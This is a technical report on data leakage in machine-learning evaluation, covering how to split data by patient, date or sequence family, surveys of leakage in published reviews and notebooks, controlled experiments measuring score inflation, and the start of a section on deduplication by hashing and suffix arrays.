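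The 1.45-point fall is close to the variation between runs with different random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 1.02. Hou and colleagues rely more on the fact that all eight networks they tested scored lower with the clean split. They point out that this is weaker evidence than eight independent experiments, because the networks shared the same data and leak.

They also argue that the leak had made useless design features look useful. With the split by cell, their full network beat four simplified versions by 0.37 to 0.78 points, while with the clean split the differences ranged from −0.08 to 0.24. But the network's accuracy on the leaky split had a standard deviation of 0.45 between seeds, so the original advantages may have been noise. The leak seems a more likely explanation for the apparent benefit of a change to the final layer. The change seemed to add 7.0 points on images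 from another laboratory, but after training on the clean split the gain was 1.8 points, with a seed variation of 5.5.

Some datasets have leakage in their official split. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans tissue in layers so thin that neighbouring images can look nearly identical. Kermany and colleagues released the best-known public collection of retinal OCT images. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) reports, based on patient numbers in the filenames, that 92% of the test images in the collection's second version came from patients who were also in the training set. The third version has no such overlap. The same small network scored 91.1% on the second version's official split and 70.4% on the third's.

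The two versions also contain different numbers of images, so Tampu and colleagues made new splits within each dataset, which gives a fairer comparison.

| Dataset | Accuracy, split by image | Accuracy, split by patient or scan |
|---|---|---|
| Kermany, version 2 | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Kermany, version 3 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Srinivasan, retinas of 45 people | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| AIIMS, breast tissue of 45 people | 97.8% | 93.5% |

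The official split of version 2 gave an even higher score than a random split by image. Tampu and colleagues attribute this to both the shared patients and test images that closely match a training image. The gap is smallest for breast tissue, where the network already did well on new people, so its score could not rise much.

They also tried random labels, but found only weak evidence of the leak in Kermany's second version (p = 0.071). This was probably because they trained on random labels but scored the predictions against the true ones. A network that recognised every test patient would have returned the random labels, which match the true ones only by chance. Yagis and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same random labels in training and testing.

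### Time

Records can also be related because they come from neighbouring dates. Suppose a power company wants to forecast tomorrow's demand. A random split may put a Wednesday in the test set and the days before and after it in the training set. The model can then use Thursday's demand to help estimate Wednesday's, but in real use Thursday's demand would not be known yet.

Preventing this takes two cut-offs. The first excludes inputs recorded after the moment of prediction, as in the sepsis example. The second, needed when the claim is about the future, excludes training records whose outcomes weren't known before the test period began. For example, a hospital that predicts relapse within a year won't know the outcome for a patient treated in December 2024 until December 2025. If the test period starts before then, that patient can't be in the training set.

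A study can keep related people on the same side of the split without withholding all data about people in the test set. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 or earlier. The organisers kept each household on one side of the split, along with married or registered partners who lived apart, because partners usually have the same children. Contestants could still use the earlier data of people in the test set, for example to check whether somebody's sister had recently given birth. This was legitimate because a forecaster at the end of 2020 would have had the same information.

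Such a forecaster would not have known who had a child in the next three years, but the training labels came from that period. So the contest measured how well models predict births for other households over the same three years. If birth rates changed after 2023, the models could do worse, and the test would not show it. Even so, the best F1 scores were only 0.59 with population registers and 0.76 with survey data.

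Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that the national statistics office's method of identifying unmarried couples who live together may leak information despite the split. This would happen if the method used later events to decide who was a couple in 2020.

### Similarity in biological sequences

Patients and households usually have identifiers, but families of proteins often don't. Evolution produces new proteins through small changes to old ones, so sequences with a common ancestor tend to resemble each other and function similarly. Chemists create similar families when they make dozens of variants of a promising molecule. A random split puts members of each family in both the training and test sets, and a model can then predict a test molecule's properties from its relatives.

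Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, describe a program that infers these families from the sequences and splits the data accordingly. It works in four steps:

1. It links two sequences if they are at least about 50% identical, meaning that they have the same building block at half or more of their positions once aligned. The user can change this threshold.
2. It looks for groups of linked sequences. The simplest rule would keep any two sequences together if a chain of links connects them, but such chains can run through most of a dataset and leave nothing to split. The program can therefore cut large groups into smaller, densely linked communities.
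3. It assigns whole communities to the training or test set.
4. It deletes every training sequence that still has a link to a test sequence.

Comparing every pair is slow in large datasets, since even 11,059 sequences form 61 million pairs. The program instead uses an approximate search for near neighbours, which misses a few links.

Lavertu and colleagues tested it on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short protein chains that stop bacteria from growing. The task was to predict the concentration needed to stop the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They compared their split with a random one and with one based on MMseqs2, a standard protein-clustering tool, also set to 50% identity. All three training sets were the same size. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over ten splits.

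| Model | Random split | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

MMseqs2 takes shortcuts to save time, and many test peptides still had a relative in the training set above the 50% limit. Only a few did with Refnd. The neural network clearly led on the random split but lost that lead under Refnd, so much of its advantage probably came from recognising peptide families.

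Results from one random split support this explanation. The neural network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and 0.498 for the 231 whose closest training peptide was at most 50% identical.

A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. A laboratory that will use the model on small variants of known peptides needs a test set with close relatives, so the Refnd score may be too pessimistic for its purposes. Lavertu and colleagues suggest that users collect a sample of the molecules the model will have to handle, measure how far each one is from its nearest training molecule, and pick a threshold that puts the test molecules at similar distances.

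### The splits that come with a benchmark

Researchers who use a public benchmark usually accept its split, partly to compare their scores with earlier ones. The UCR archive is the standard benchmark for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heart trace. It has 128 datasets, each with a fixed training and test set. Swelam, Küken and colleagues traced every dataset to its source and checked whether its training and test sets were independent (*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, 2026).

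| Verdict | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Leak: the same series is in both sets | 17 |
| Leak: both sets share a source, such as a person or a recording | 24 |
| Not enough information to tell | 65 |
| Different days or periods of one continuing process | 7 |
| Artificial data, not assessed in this way | 8 |
| Properly separated | 7 |

The 17 cases of duplication are certain because a program compared the numbers in the files. The other verdicts needed more judgement. Language-model agents read the sources and drafted the records, other agents checked them, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

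The number of copies is a poor predictor of how much they raise a score. In PowerCons, a set of electricity records, 37% of the test series also occur in the training set. But MiniRocket, a popular classifier, got 99.1% of the other test series right, so the copies raised its score by only 0.3 percentage points. In Crop, which has satellite measurements of fields, 16% of the test series are copies. MiniRocket got 99.2% of those right and 72.2% of the rest, so the copies raised its score by about 4.4 points, assuming they would otherwise have been as hard as the rest.

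Records that share a source can be much harder to notice. In Wafer, a dataset of chip-manufacturing measurements, each silicon wafer produced six sensor traces, which the archive treats as separate cases. Swelam and colleagues matched the cases to the raw files and found that 690 wafers and 99 of the 104 production runs had traces on both sides of the split.

### Keeping people apart, or keeping them in

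Splitting by person is right for the brain scans, but it wouldn't work for some other tasks. Two UCR datasets come from the same recordings of muscle signals, in which five people repeatedly gripped objects in six ways. In the first dataset, the model classifies the grip. All five people are in both the training and test sets, so the score can't show that the model works for a new user. This split should have kept each person on one side.

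In the second dataset, the model has to name the person, so all five people must appear on both sides of the split. The test recordings need to come from a different day than the training recordings. But each person had only one recording session, and the archive divided its repetitions between the two sets. A model could therefore succeed by recognising how the electrodes sat on the arm that day, and splitting the existing data differently wouldn't fix this.

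The three datasets that gave the audit its title have the same flaw. The original experiment tested whether blood and airway pressure could reveal that a pig was bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a trace. The training set has the first part of each recording, and the test set has a later part.

The same recordings can support different claims depending on how they are split. Two gesture datasets, GesturePebbleZ1 and GesturePebbleZ2, use smartwatch recordings of four people on two occasions. In GesturePebbleZ1, the training data come from the first occasion and the test data from the second, with all four people in both. In GesturePebbleZ2, two people's recordings are used for training and the other two's for testing. Swelam and colleagues class the GesturePebbleZ1 split as a leak because they assume that the watch must work for new wearers. If each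 owner first trained the watch on a few gestures of their own, GesturePebbleZ1 would be the better test.

### Choosing the unit from the claim

As with annotators, the right split depends on the claim. Baygin and colleagues recommend first deciding what will be new when somebody uses the model. The table applies this rule to some common claims.

| The model is meant to work on | Hold out whole | Both sides may share |
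|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | Patients, with all their scans and visits | Hospitals and machines |
| New hospitals | Hospitals, with all their patients | Makes of machine that the new hospitals will also use |
| Later dates | Periods that begin after the last training outcome | Patients and hospitals that will return |
| New recordings of known people | Recording sessions | People |
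| New protein families | Groups of similar sequences | Laboratories and measurement methods |

In practice, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim in one sentence that names everything that will be new.
2. Find the identifiers that link records to those units, and check that they are reliable. Two merged archives may number the same patient differently, as in the wrist example. If there are no identifiers, compare the records themselves or make a narrower claim.
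3. Assign whole units to the training and test sets. Use the same rule for the validation set and for every inner loop of cross-validation, or the choice of settings will favour models that recognise familiar units.
4. Balance the labels between the two sets only as far as this is possible without breaking up a unit.
5. Check that no unit is on both sides, and look at the training record closest to each of a sample of test records.

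Rerunning the analysis with a random split also helps. A much higher score suggests that the model can recognise the units, but a small difference doesn't prove that the units are independent.

Some claims are that a model works on data that is new in two ways. One split can be enough, since holding out hospitals also holds out their patients, provided no patient attended more than one hospital. But a claim about new patients and later dates requires splitting by both patient and date. The training set should then contain only training patients' records from before the cut-off date, and the test set only test patients' records from after it. If 80% of patients and 80% of the period go to training, and visits are spread evenly, the training set contains 64% of the records and the test set 4%. The researcher has to leave out the remaining 32%.

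### What a stricter split costs

Deleting records is one cost of a stricter split. In the peptide experiment, Refnd kept an average of about 8,870 of the 11,059 sequences, so roughly a fifth of the data went unused. The larger cost is greater uncertainty, because the test set contains far fewer independent units than records. Baygin and colleagues give a rough formula for the effective number of records:

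N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of records, m is the average number per person and ρ is the correlation between records of the same person. With 600 EEG segments from 30 people and ρ = 0.6, the effective number is 600/12.4, or about 48. If ρ were 1, it would be 30, the number of people. Since ρ is seldom known, they advise researchers to treat the number of people as the sample size when the claim is about new people.

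In the EEG study, Brookshire and colleagues got a much wider confidence interval when they split by person than when they split by segment. For Alzheimer's disease, the 95% interval ran from 43.1% to 64.8% with the split by person, and from 99.1% to 100% with the split by segment. Hou and colleagues also found more uncertainty in the malaria score when they resampled whole slides than when they treated the cells as independent. The margin rose from about 0.6 points either way to 1.2 points for two of their three test sets and 3.3 for the third.

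The data never justified narrower margins, but the wider ones do limit what a small study can show. A team with three hospitals can hold out each in turn, but three results reveal little about how much hospitals vary in general. A test set with three patients who have the disease can't reliably measure sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model detects, because a single missed case changes it by 33 percentage points. Repeating the split with other random seeds shows how much the result depends on the choice of test patients, but it adds no new patients. To narrow the margins, researchers have to recruit more patients or hospitals, because extra slices or segments from the same people hardly help.

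## Which stages leak most often and which inflate scores most

Leakage can start at any of the four stages, but some stages leak more often than others, and some leaks inflate scores far more. Published reviews and a large scan of code give some idea of how often leaks occur. The best evidence on score inflation comes from two 2026 experiments that ran leaky and clean procedures on the same data.

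### Pitfalls in 41 reviews

Princeton University's running list covers 41 published reviews and the pitfalls each reported. Counting each pitfall once per review gives 65 entries across the eight types in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, plus one labelled "others". The list doesn't sort the pitfalls by stage, so the grouping below is this report's own.

| Stage | Type of leak and number of reviews | Entries | Share |
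|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | No test set (14), non-independence (11), temporal leakage (4) | 29 | 45% |
| Preparation | Pre-processing on both sets (10), feature selection on both sets (9) | 19 | 29% |
| Collection | Sampling bias (6), duplicates (4) | 10 | 15% |
| Collection or annotation | Illegitimate features (7) | 7 | 11% |

Splitting comes first mainly because 14 reviews found papers with no test set. These papers arguably belong in a separate category, since their data was never split. Without those entries, preparation leads with 19 of 51 and splitting has 15.

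Splitting also leads when we count papers instead of reviews. Twelve reviews, covering 346 of the 648 affected papers, found pitfalls from more than one stage, and the list doesn't show which pitfalls each paper had. The reviews covering the other 302 papers each found pitfalls from a single stage: splitting for 201 papers, preparation for 92, and collection or annotation for 9. Splitting still leads, with 122 papers, when we exclude reviews that found only missing test sets.

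These counts don't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole, because reviewers tend to look where they suspect a problem. The list doesn't give the number of papers examined for 21 of the 41 reviews. Among the other 20, the share of papers affected ranges from 15% (18 of 122 neuroimaging papers) to 100% (all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging). One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

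The numbers for collection and annotation are probably also low because such leaks are hard to notice. A reviewer can often spot a missing test set from the methods section, but needs the image files to discover that sick and healthy patients' scans differ in size. Some preparation leaks are also hard to spot. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught the errors in the four civil-war papers by reading the papers alone. Annotation has the lowest count because the taxonomy has no type for it.

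### Leaks in public notebooks

Code gives a less selective picture. For *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues collected the notebooks in all GitHub repositories created in September 2021. Notebooks combine code with its output, and data scientists do much of their work in them. The researchers kept the 107,603 notebooks that used one of three common machine-learning libraries. Apicella and colleagues criticised this scan for ignoring the task.

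Their program traces each dataset through the code without running it. It marks every operation that computes something across rows, such as an average, and every operation that creates new rows from old ones. It then finds the commands that train or score a model and looks for three patterns:

- the training data depends on something computed from the test rows;
- the training and test data share rows, or have rows derived from the same originals;
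- every model in the notebook is scored only on data that the notebook uses for scoring more than once.

The table shows the percentage of notebooks with each pattern.

| Notebooks | Number | Joint preparation | Shared rows | Reused test data | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| In popular repositories | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
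| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Student assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Competition entries, most votes | 312 | 56.1 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Competition entries, most recent | 358 | 55.8 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

The most common problem is reuse of the test data, which happens when a researcher scores one model after another on the same test set. It arises after the split, so a correct split doesn't prevent it. It isn't one of the eight types in the Princeton list.

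The true rates are probably higher. Yang and colleagues checked 100 random notebooks by hand and found leakage in 40. In the 94 notebooks that the program could read, it detected 40 of the 59 leaks and raised one false alarm. However, some of the reuse it reports may be harmless, because a developer may compare models in the notebook and keep the real test data elsewhere.

The high rate for competition entries comes from two Kaggle contests. The organisers gave entrants the test inputs without the labels, and many entrants combined the test and training files before preparing the data. This isn't a leak within the contest, because the model will not be used on any other records, but it becomes one when someone copies the code into a project that has to handle new cases.

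Most of the preparation leaks were probably mild. Scaling was one of the most common sources, and about a third of the notebooks that scaled their data had preparation leakage. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, the leaks often made little or no difference to accuracy. They couldn't test this systematically because public notebooks are hard to rerun.

Only 5.5% of the notebooks used the pipeline tools meant to prevent such leaks, and 18.1% of those notebooks still had preparation leakage. In the examples the researchers inspected, the programmer had often left part of the preparation outside the pipeline.

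The scan doesn't show how splitting compares with collection or annotation, because Yang and colleagues excluded label leakage and bad splits of related records. Finding these requires knowing what the data mean. For example, the scan would not flag a notebook that randomly splits slices of the same brain between training and test sets.

### Why medical reviews disagree

Reviews of medical research differ widely on how common leakage is. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, judged only 2 of 44 studies to be fully sound. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rated 85 of 91 brain and spine imaging studies at low risk of leakage. Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review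 of dental X-ray research, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed splitting the data by patient.

The reviewers counted different things:

| Studies | What a study needed to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 44 on Alzheimer's disease | A split by person, a test on an independent group of patients, and control for confounders such as age and scanner | 2 (5%) |
| The same 44 | Explicit confirmation of a split by person, with no other major concerns | 27 (61%) |
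| 91 on brain and spine imaging | Training and test data clearly separated by patient or hospital | 85 (93%) |
| 16 on dental X-rays | Explicit confirmation of a split by patient | 4 (25%) |

Much of the contrast between 2 of 44 and 85 of 91 disappears when both figures cover only leakage. By that standard, 27 of the 44 Alzheimer's studies had a low risk of leakage, 11 had a moderate risk, usually because they described their methods too vaguely to judge, and six had a high risk.

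The dental figure is low partly because papers had to state the level of the split to pass. The other 12 publications either split by image or didn't say, so at least 4 of the 16 split correctly. The level of the split matters in dentistry because a full set of X-rays has 14 to 20 images of one mouth.

Search terms probably explain part of the remaining gap. Sulaimanov and colleagues searched for papers from 2025 that mentioned at least one of "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" or "data leakage". Researchers who use these words are more likely to have thought about the problem. Of the 91 studies, 75.8% had tested their model on outside data. In *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026) searched mainly for terms describing the disease and the methods, and found that only about 4%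 of 278 studies had used an independent group of patients. The two reviews cover different diseases, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Practice may also have improved. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure represents two of only three studies.

They also found that studies with a higher risk of leakage reported higher accuracy. The mean was 78.5% for low-risk studies, 91.3% for moderate-risk ones and 97.1% for high-risk ones. This is consistent with the inflated accuracy seen when researchers split brain scans by slice. But the studies also differed in their data and methods, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the effect of leakage.

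### What engineers notice

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten people at one carmaker whose teams develop systems that recognise objects on the road or monitor the driver. The majority said that leaks were most likely to occur during splitting. Two thought they could occur anywhere between collection and training, and another engineer pointed to the stage when the team chooses which images to collect and annotate.

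All six interviewees who worked directly on data or models had come across leakage. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% of them to training. Another described training and test images taken while driving in different directions, which looked different but showed the same place.

The second leak began at collection, when the cars recorded one place twice, but took effect only at the split. It can also be attributed to splitting, because a different split would have prevented it. The tally of reviews has the same ambiguity, since it counts duplicates under collection and related records under splitting, although both usually exist before anyone divides the data. Splitting would lead by much less if each leak were counted under the stage where it originated.

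### Measuring inflation on the same data

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured inflation by running leaky and clean procedures on each of 2,047 public datasets. Comparing scores across studies is a poor way to measure it, because studies that leak differ from those that don't in many other ways. All the datasets are tables with a yes/no label, and the median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features.

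For each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation and then repeated it with one deliberate mistake, using the same folds and random seed. The inflation is the leaky AUC minus the clean one. As a control, Roth compared clean runs that differed only in their seed. A random forest's AUC typically varied between seeds by 0.0027 (one standard deviation), so average effects smaller than about 0.003 are negligible.

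Scaling before the split changed the AUC by 0.000 on average, and PCA before the split raised it by 0.001. Applying scaling, PCA and category encoding together to the full dataset lowered the AUC by 0.007. These steps don't use the labels, so the results agree with the small effects described earlier for preparation.

Steps that use the labels inflated scores more. Target encoding before the split raised the AUC by 0.021 across 1,208 datasets with categorical features. Feature selection before the split raised it by only 0.001 when there were few features for the number of rows, but by 0.018 on the 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows. On some datasets with about as many features as rows, the increase was as large as 0.10.

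### Choosing a model on the test set

Reusing the test set inflates scores because the best of several results is usually partly lucky. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher scores them on 400 test records. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or two percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would exceed the true accuracy by 1.54 standard errors on average, or about three points. With 10,000 test records, the excess would be 0.6 points. The excess is usually smaller than this because the models tend to fail on the same difficult records.

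To measure the effect of choosing a configuration by its test score, Roth prepared 19 configurations of three algorithms. In the leaky procedure, Roth took a random subset and reported the configuration with the best test score. In the clean procedure, Roth picked a configuration at random.

| Configurations compared | Average change in AUC | Datasets with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
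| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

The top row looks wrong, because with one configuration there is nothing to choose and the average difference should be zero, not −0.021. Roth attributes the difference to noise, but noise would average out over 2,047 datasets. The leaky and clean procedures must therefore differ in something other than the choice. If the same difference affects the other rows, choosing among ten configurations adds about 0.06 rather than 0.04.

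Part of the gain is real improvement rather than leakage, because the best of ten configurations usually is better than a random one. Roth tried to separate this improvement from luck by refitting the same algorithm with different random seeds. Models that differ only in their seed should be about equally good, so any gain from reporting the best seed is luck. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.045, and from this Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing a configuration on a dataset of typical size.

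That estimate is uncertain, because in a second seed experiment, picking the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. If 0.016 is the right figure for luck, luck explains only 40% of the 0.040.

Roth also repeated several of the experiments on samples of different sizes. The table shows the average change in AUC.

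| Rows in the sample | Oversampling | Best of ten seeds | Choosing a model on the test set | Scaling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.247 | +0.137 | +0.115 | +0.005 |
| 200 | +0.177 | +0.084 | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| 1,000 | +0.079 | +0.056 | +0.048 | +0.001 |
| 2,000 | +0.069 | +0.059 | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| 5,000 | not reported | +0.007 | +0.036 | +0.000 |
| 10,000 | not reported | +0.005 | +0.039 | +0.000 |

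More data greatly reduces the gain from picking a lucky seed, but the gain from choosing a model on the test set hardly changes above 5,000 rows. Roth attributes most of this remaining gain to real differences between models, and estimates that luck accounts for 16% of it at 5,000 rows and 8% at 100,000.

The pattern is plausible, since luck matters less in larger test sets, but the table probably exaggerates how suddenly the seed effect disappears. If luck shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as Roth assumes, the effect should have fallen from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000, but the table reports 0.007. The results for 5,000 rows and above also come from a different group of datasets (152 larger ones instead of 239), which may explain some of the drop.

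The easiest way to prevent test-set reuse is to keep the test labels away from the people who build the model. Yang and colleagues describe contests that divide the hidden test data into two parts. Entrants get repeated feedback from one part, which therefore serves as a validation set, and the organisers use the other only once, for the final ranking.

### Copied records and flexible models

How much a copied record raises the score depends on how well the model can memorise it. Roth put copies of 5%, 10% or 30% of the test rows into the training data and compared six algorithms. To compare them, Roth used a standardised effect, the average gain in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% of the test rows copied, the results were:

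| Algorithm | How it uses individual training records | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Summarises each feature separately | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | Fits one weight per feature | 0.44 |
| XGBoost | Adds up many small decision trees, with limits on their size | 0.78 |
| Random forest | Averages many trees, each fitted to a random sample | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | Stores every record | 1.01 |
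| Single decision tree | Can grow until it fits every record | 1.11 |

A large standardised effect means the gain was consistent, but the gain may still be small. The AUC gap between logistic regression and the single tree was 0.011 when 5% of the test rows were copied and 0.064 when 30% were.

Oversampling before the split had some of the largest effects in the study, especially on small datasets. On 777 datasets with a rare class, the standardised effect was 0.55 for SMOTE, about the same as the 0.56 for simply repeating records.

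Inflation from different leaks doesn't add up. When Roth combined four of them (scaling, feature selection, copied rows and tuning on the test set), the total inflation in the median dataset was only 3% of the sum of the separate effects. Some overlap is expected because a score can't rise above 1.0. But the combined inflation was smaller than the largest of the four leaks should have produced alone, which is another reason to suspect that the baselines differ between experiments.

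### Time and groups

Cross-validation with random folds can't reveal that a model has learned from the future, because every fold mixes earlier and later records. Roth therefore ran a separate test on 129 datasets with a column that appeared to contain times or dates. For each dataset, Roth compared a random split with one that trained only on the past. Roth also did a third run with shuffled rows to correct for the past-only split's smaller training sets.

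| Datasets | Number | Inflation from ignoring time |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange rates, as a control | 92 | −0.006 |
| Real time stamps | 14 | +0.023 |
| Columns that only look like times, such as hours worked per week | 23 | +0.002 |

The control gave a result close to zero, as Roth expected, because past exchange rates contain hardly any usable pattern. The +0.023 average is weak evidence because it rests on 14 datasets, only eight of which had a positive effect. On credit-card fraud, the inflation was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 records but 0.013 in the full set of about 284,000. If the average uses 0.12, this dataset alone accounts for more than a third of it.

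The study has even less evidence on group leakage. Roth found just one suitable dataset, which covers clicks on advertisements. Keeping each advertisement on one side of the split lowered the AUC by about 0.01. Most public benchmark tables no longer have the ID columns that such a test requires. If some of the 2,047 datasets contain related rows, the "clean" scores are already too high.

### A second comparison

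Roth found the main effects on half of the datasets and then confirmed them on the other half. The effects are therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of datasets, but an error in the shared code would affect both halves. The raw results aren't public yet, so Sharma's separate experiment is a useful check.

Sharma compared five leaks on eight datasets with three algorithms and five random splits, for a total of 600 pairs of leaky and clean runs. Some of the leaks were deliberately strong. For feature selection, he added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept at most 25 columns. For target encoding, he used a meaningless column with about five records per category.

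The table shows both sets of results in percentage points of AUC.

| Leak | Stage | 2,047 datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all records | Preparation | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all records | Preparation | not tested | −0.11 |
| Feature selection on all records | Preparation | 0.1 with few features, 1.8 with many | 1.93 |
| Target encoding on all records | Preparation | 2.1 | 2.42 |
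| Copies of test records in the training data | Collection | 1.3 to 2.6, with 10% of test rows copied | 1.52, with 20% copied |
| Random split of dated records | Splitting | 2.3, on 14 datasets | not tested |
| Best of ten configurations on the test set | After splitting | 4.0 | not tested |

Sharma's averages are uncertain because they come from only eight datasets. The 95% interval for target encoding runs from 0.62 to 4.89 points, so its lead over feature selection and copied records could be chance. The gap between these three leaks and the two weaker ones, scaling and medians, is much clearer. Each of the three raised the average score on at least seven of the eight datasets, while scaling and medians had no consistent effect.

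Five of the datasets were also so easy that the clean AUC was already above 0.95, which left little room for inflation. Target encoding added almost nothing on a wine dataset, where the clean AUC was 0.997, but 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where it was 0.703. The average of 2.42 points is therefore a poor guide to how much the same mistake would inflate scores on a difficult problem.

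The inflation also depended on the algorithm, and a model that is vulnerable to one leak may be fairly resistant to another. Copied records raised the AUC by 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression, which matches Roth's ordering. Leakage from feature selection raised it by about 2.5 points for logistic regression but only 0.74 for random forests. Sharma suggests that forests can ignore many of the useless columns.

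### Frequency and severity give different rankings

In the reviews, splitting is the most common source of leakage, followed by preparation, then collection and annotation. But the controlled comparisons don't support the same order for severity. On tables of about 2,000 rows in Roth's study, the largest effect came from oversampling, which is a preparation step. The next largest came from reporting the best of ten seeds and choosing a model on the test set, both of which happen after the split. Target encoding, feature selection with many features and copied records had smaller, broadly similar effects.

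Preparation can't be given a single severity rank because its steps inflate scores by very different amounts. Scaling before the split is common in notebooks and barely changes scores on tables of ordinary size. Oversampling before the split, also a preparation step, raised the AUCs of models predicting premature birth from little better than guessing to above 0.95. Whether a step uses the labels or creates copies is a better guide than its stage to how much it inflates scores.

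Splitting should probably rank high for both how often it leaks and how much it inflates scores, though the controlled comparisons barely test it. Non-independence appears in 11 of the 41 reviews, and splitting brain scans by slice added 27 to 47 points to accuracy. That is many times the inflation from any leak in the last table, and although the figures are in different units, the difference is too large for any conversion to remove.

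Leaks from collection and annotation are the hardest to rank. Reviewers seldom report them, but they can be extreme. In one mammography dataset, image size alone predicted the label perfectly, and in HaluEval a classifier could identify most of the made-up answers by their style. Nobody has measured how much these clues raise the scores of real models across many datasets, so it would be premature to rank these leaks low for frequency or severity.

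### Why images and text may differ

Neither controlled comparison included images, free text or neural networks, so the small effects of scaling and the moderate effects of copies may not apply to the models that now attract the most attention. Large networks can memorise individual examples, and an image may contain enough detail to identify a patient. Medical imaging studies also tend to have few patients and many measurements, the conditions under which feature selection did the most harm in Roth's tables.

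*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) compared five forms of leakage in brain-scan data on connections between brain regions. According to Roth's summary, small datasets made the leakage more severe.

In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), a pretrained model scored 14.11 percentage points higher on benchmark photographs that had a near-identical copy in its training data than on those that didn't. Some of the gap may exist because images that appear repeatedly on the web tend to show familiar subjects, which are easier to recognise. The effect on the whole benchmark was much smaller. Once exact copies were gone, removing the near-identical ones as well lowered accuracy only from 54.15% to 53.54%.

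Copies can lower a score when their labels conflict, as with the diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has some images in both its training and validation parts, and 98.61% of these have different labels in the two parts. Accuracy on the copied images was 30.16%, compared with 80.37% on the full validation set.

A clean comparison is much harder with language models. Roth could run each procedure twice on every table because fitting a small model takes little computing power. To do the same for a large language model, researchers would have to train it once with the test items and once without them, and they would need the complete training text to know which items it contained.

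## How deduplication finds copies

A simple way to find copies is to compare every pair of records. That works for a few thousand images, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports 38.7 billion web documents after basic filtering. These form about 7.5 × 10²⁰ pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 24,000 years to compare them all.

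Programs therefore compute a short summary of each document and look only for summaries that match. The strictest methods find only identical documents. Looser ones also find edited copies, but they need more computing and sometimes match documents that aren't copies.

### Hashing whole documents

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and different texts almost always give different ones. A deduplication program hashes each document and deletes it if the hash has already occurred. With 128-bit hashes, the chance that any two different documents among 38.7 billion have the same hash is about 2 in 10¹⁸, so false matches aren't a practical concern.

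Changing one character changes the hash, so hash matching misses every edited copy. For example, a web page that displays the current date gets a new hash each day.

Hashing only part of a document can find copies that differ elsewhere. C4 was deduplicated by hashing each paragraph, and RealNews, a collection of news articles, by hashing the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues still found that 3.04% of C4's training documents and 13.63% of those in RealNews had near-duplicates. One 61-word passage occurred 61,036 times in C4.

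### Suffix arrays

Suffix arrays find passages that repeat inside documents that otherwise differ. A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana", the array is 6 4 2 1 5 3:

| Sorted suffix | Starts at letter | Opening letters shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
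| ana | 4 | a |
| anana | 2 | ana |
| banana | 1 | none |
| na | 5 | none |
| nana | 3 | na |

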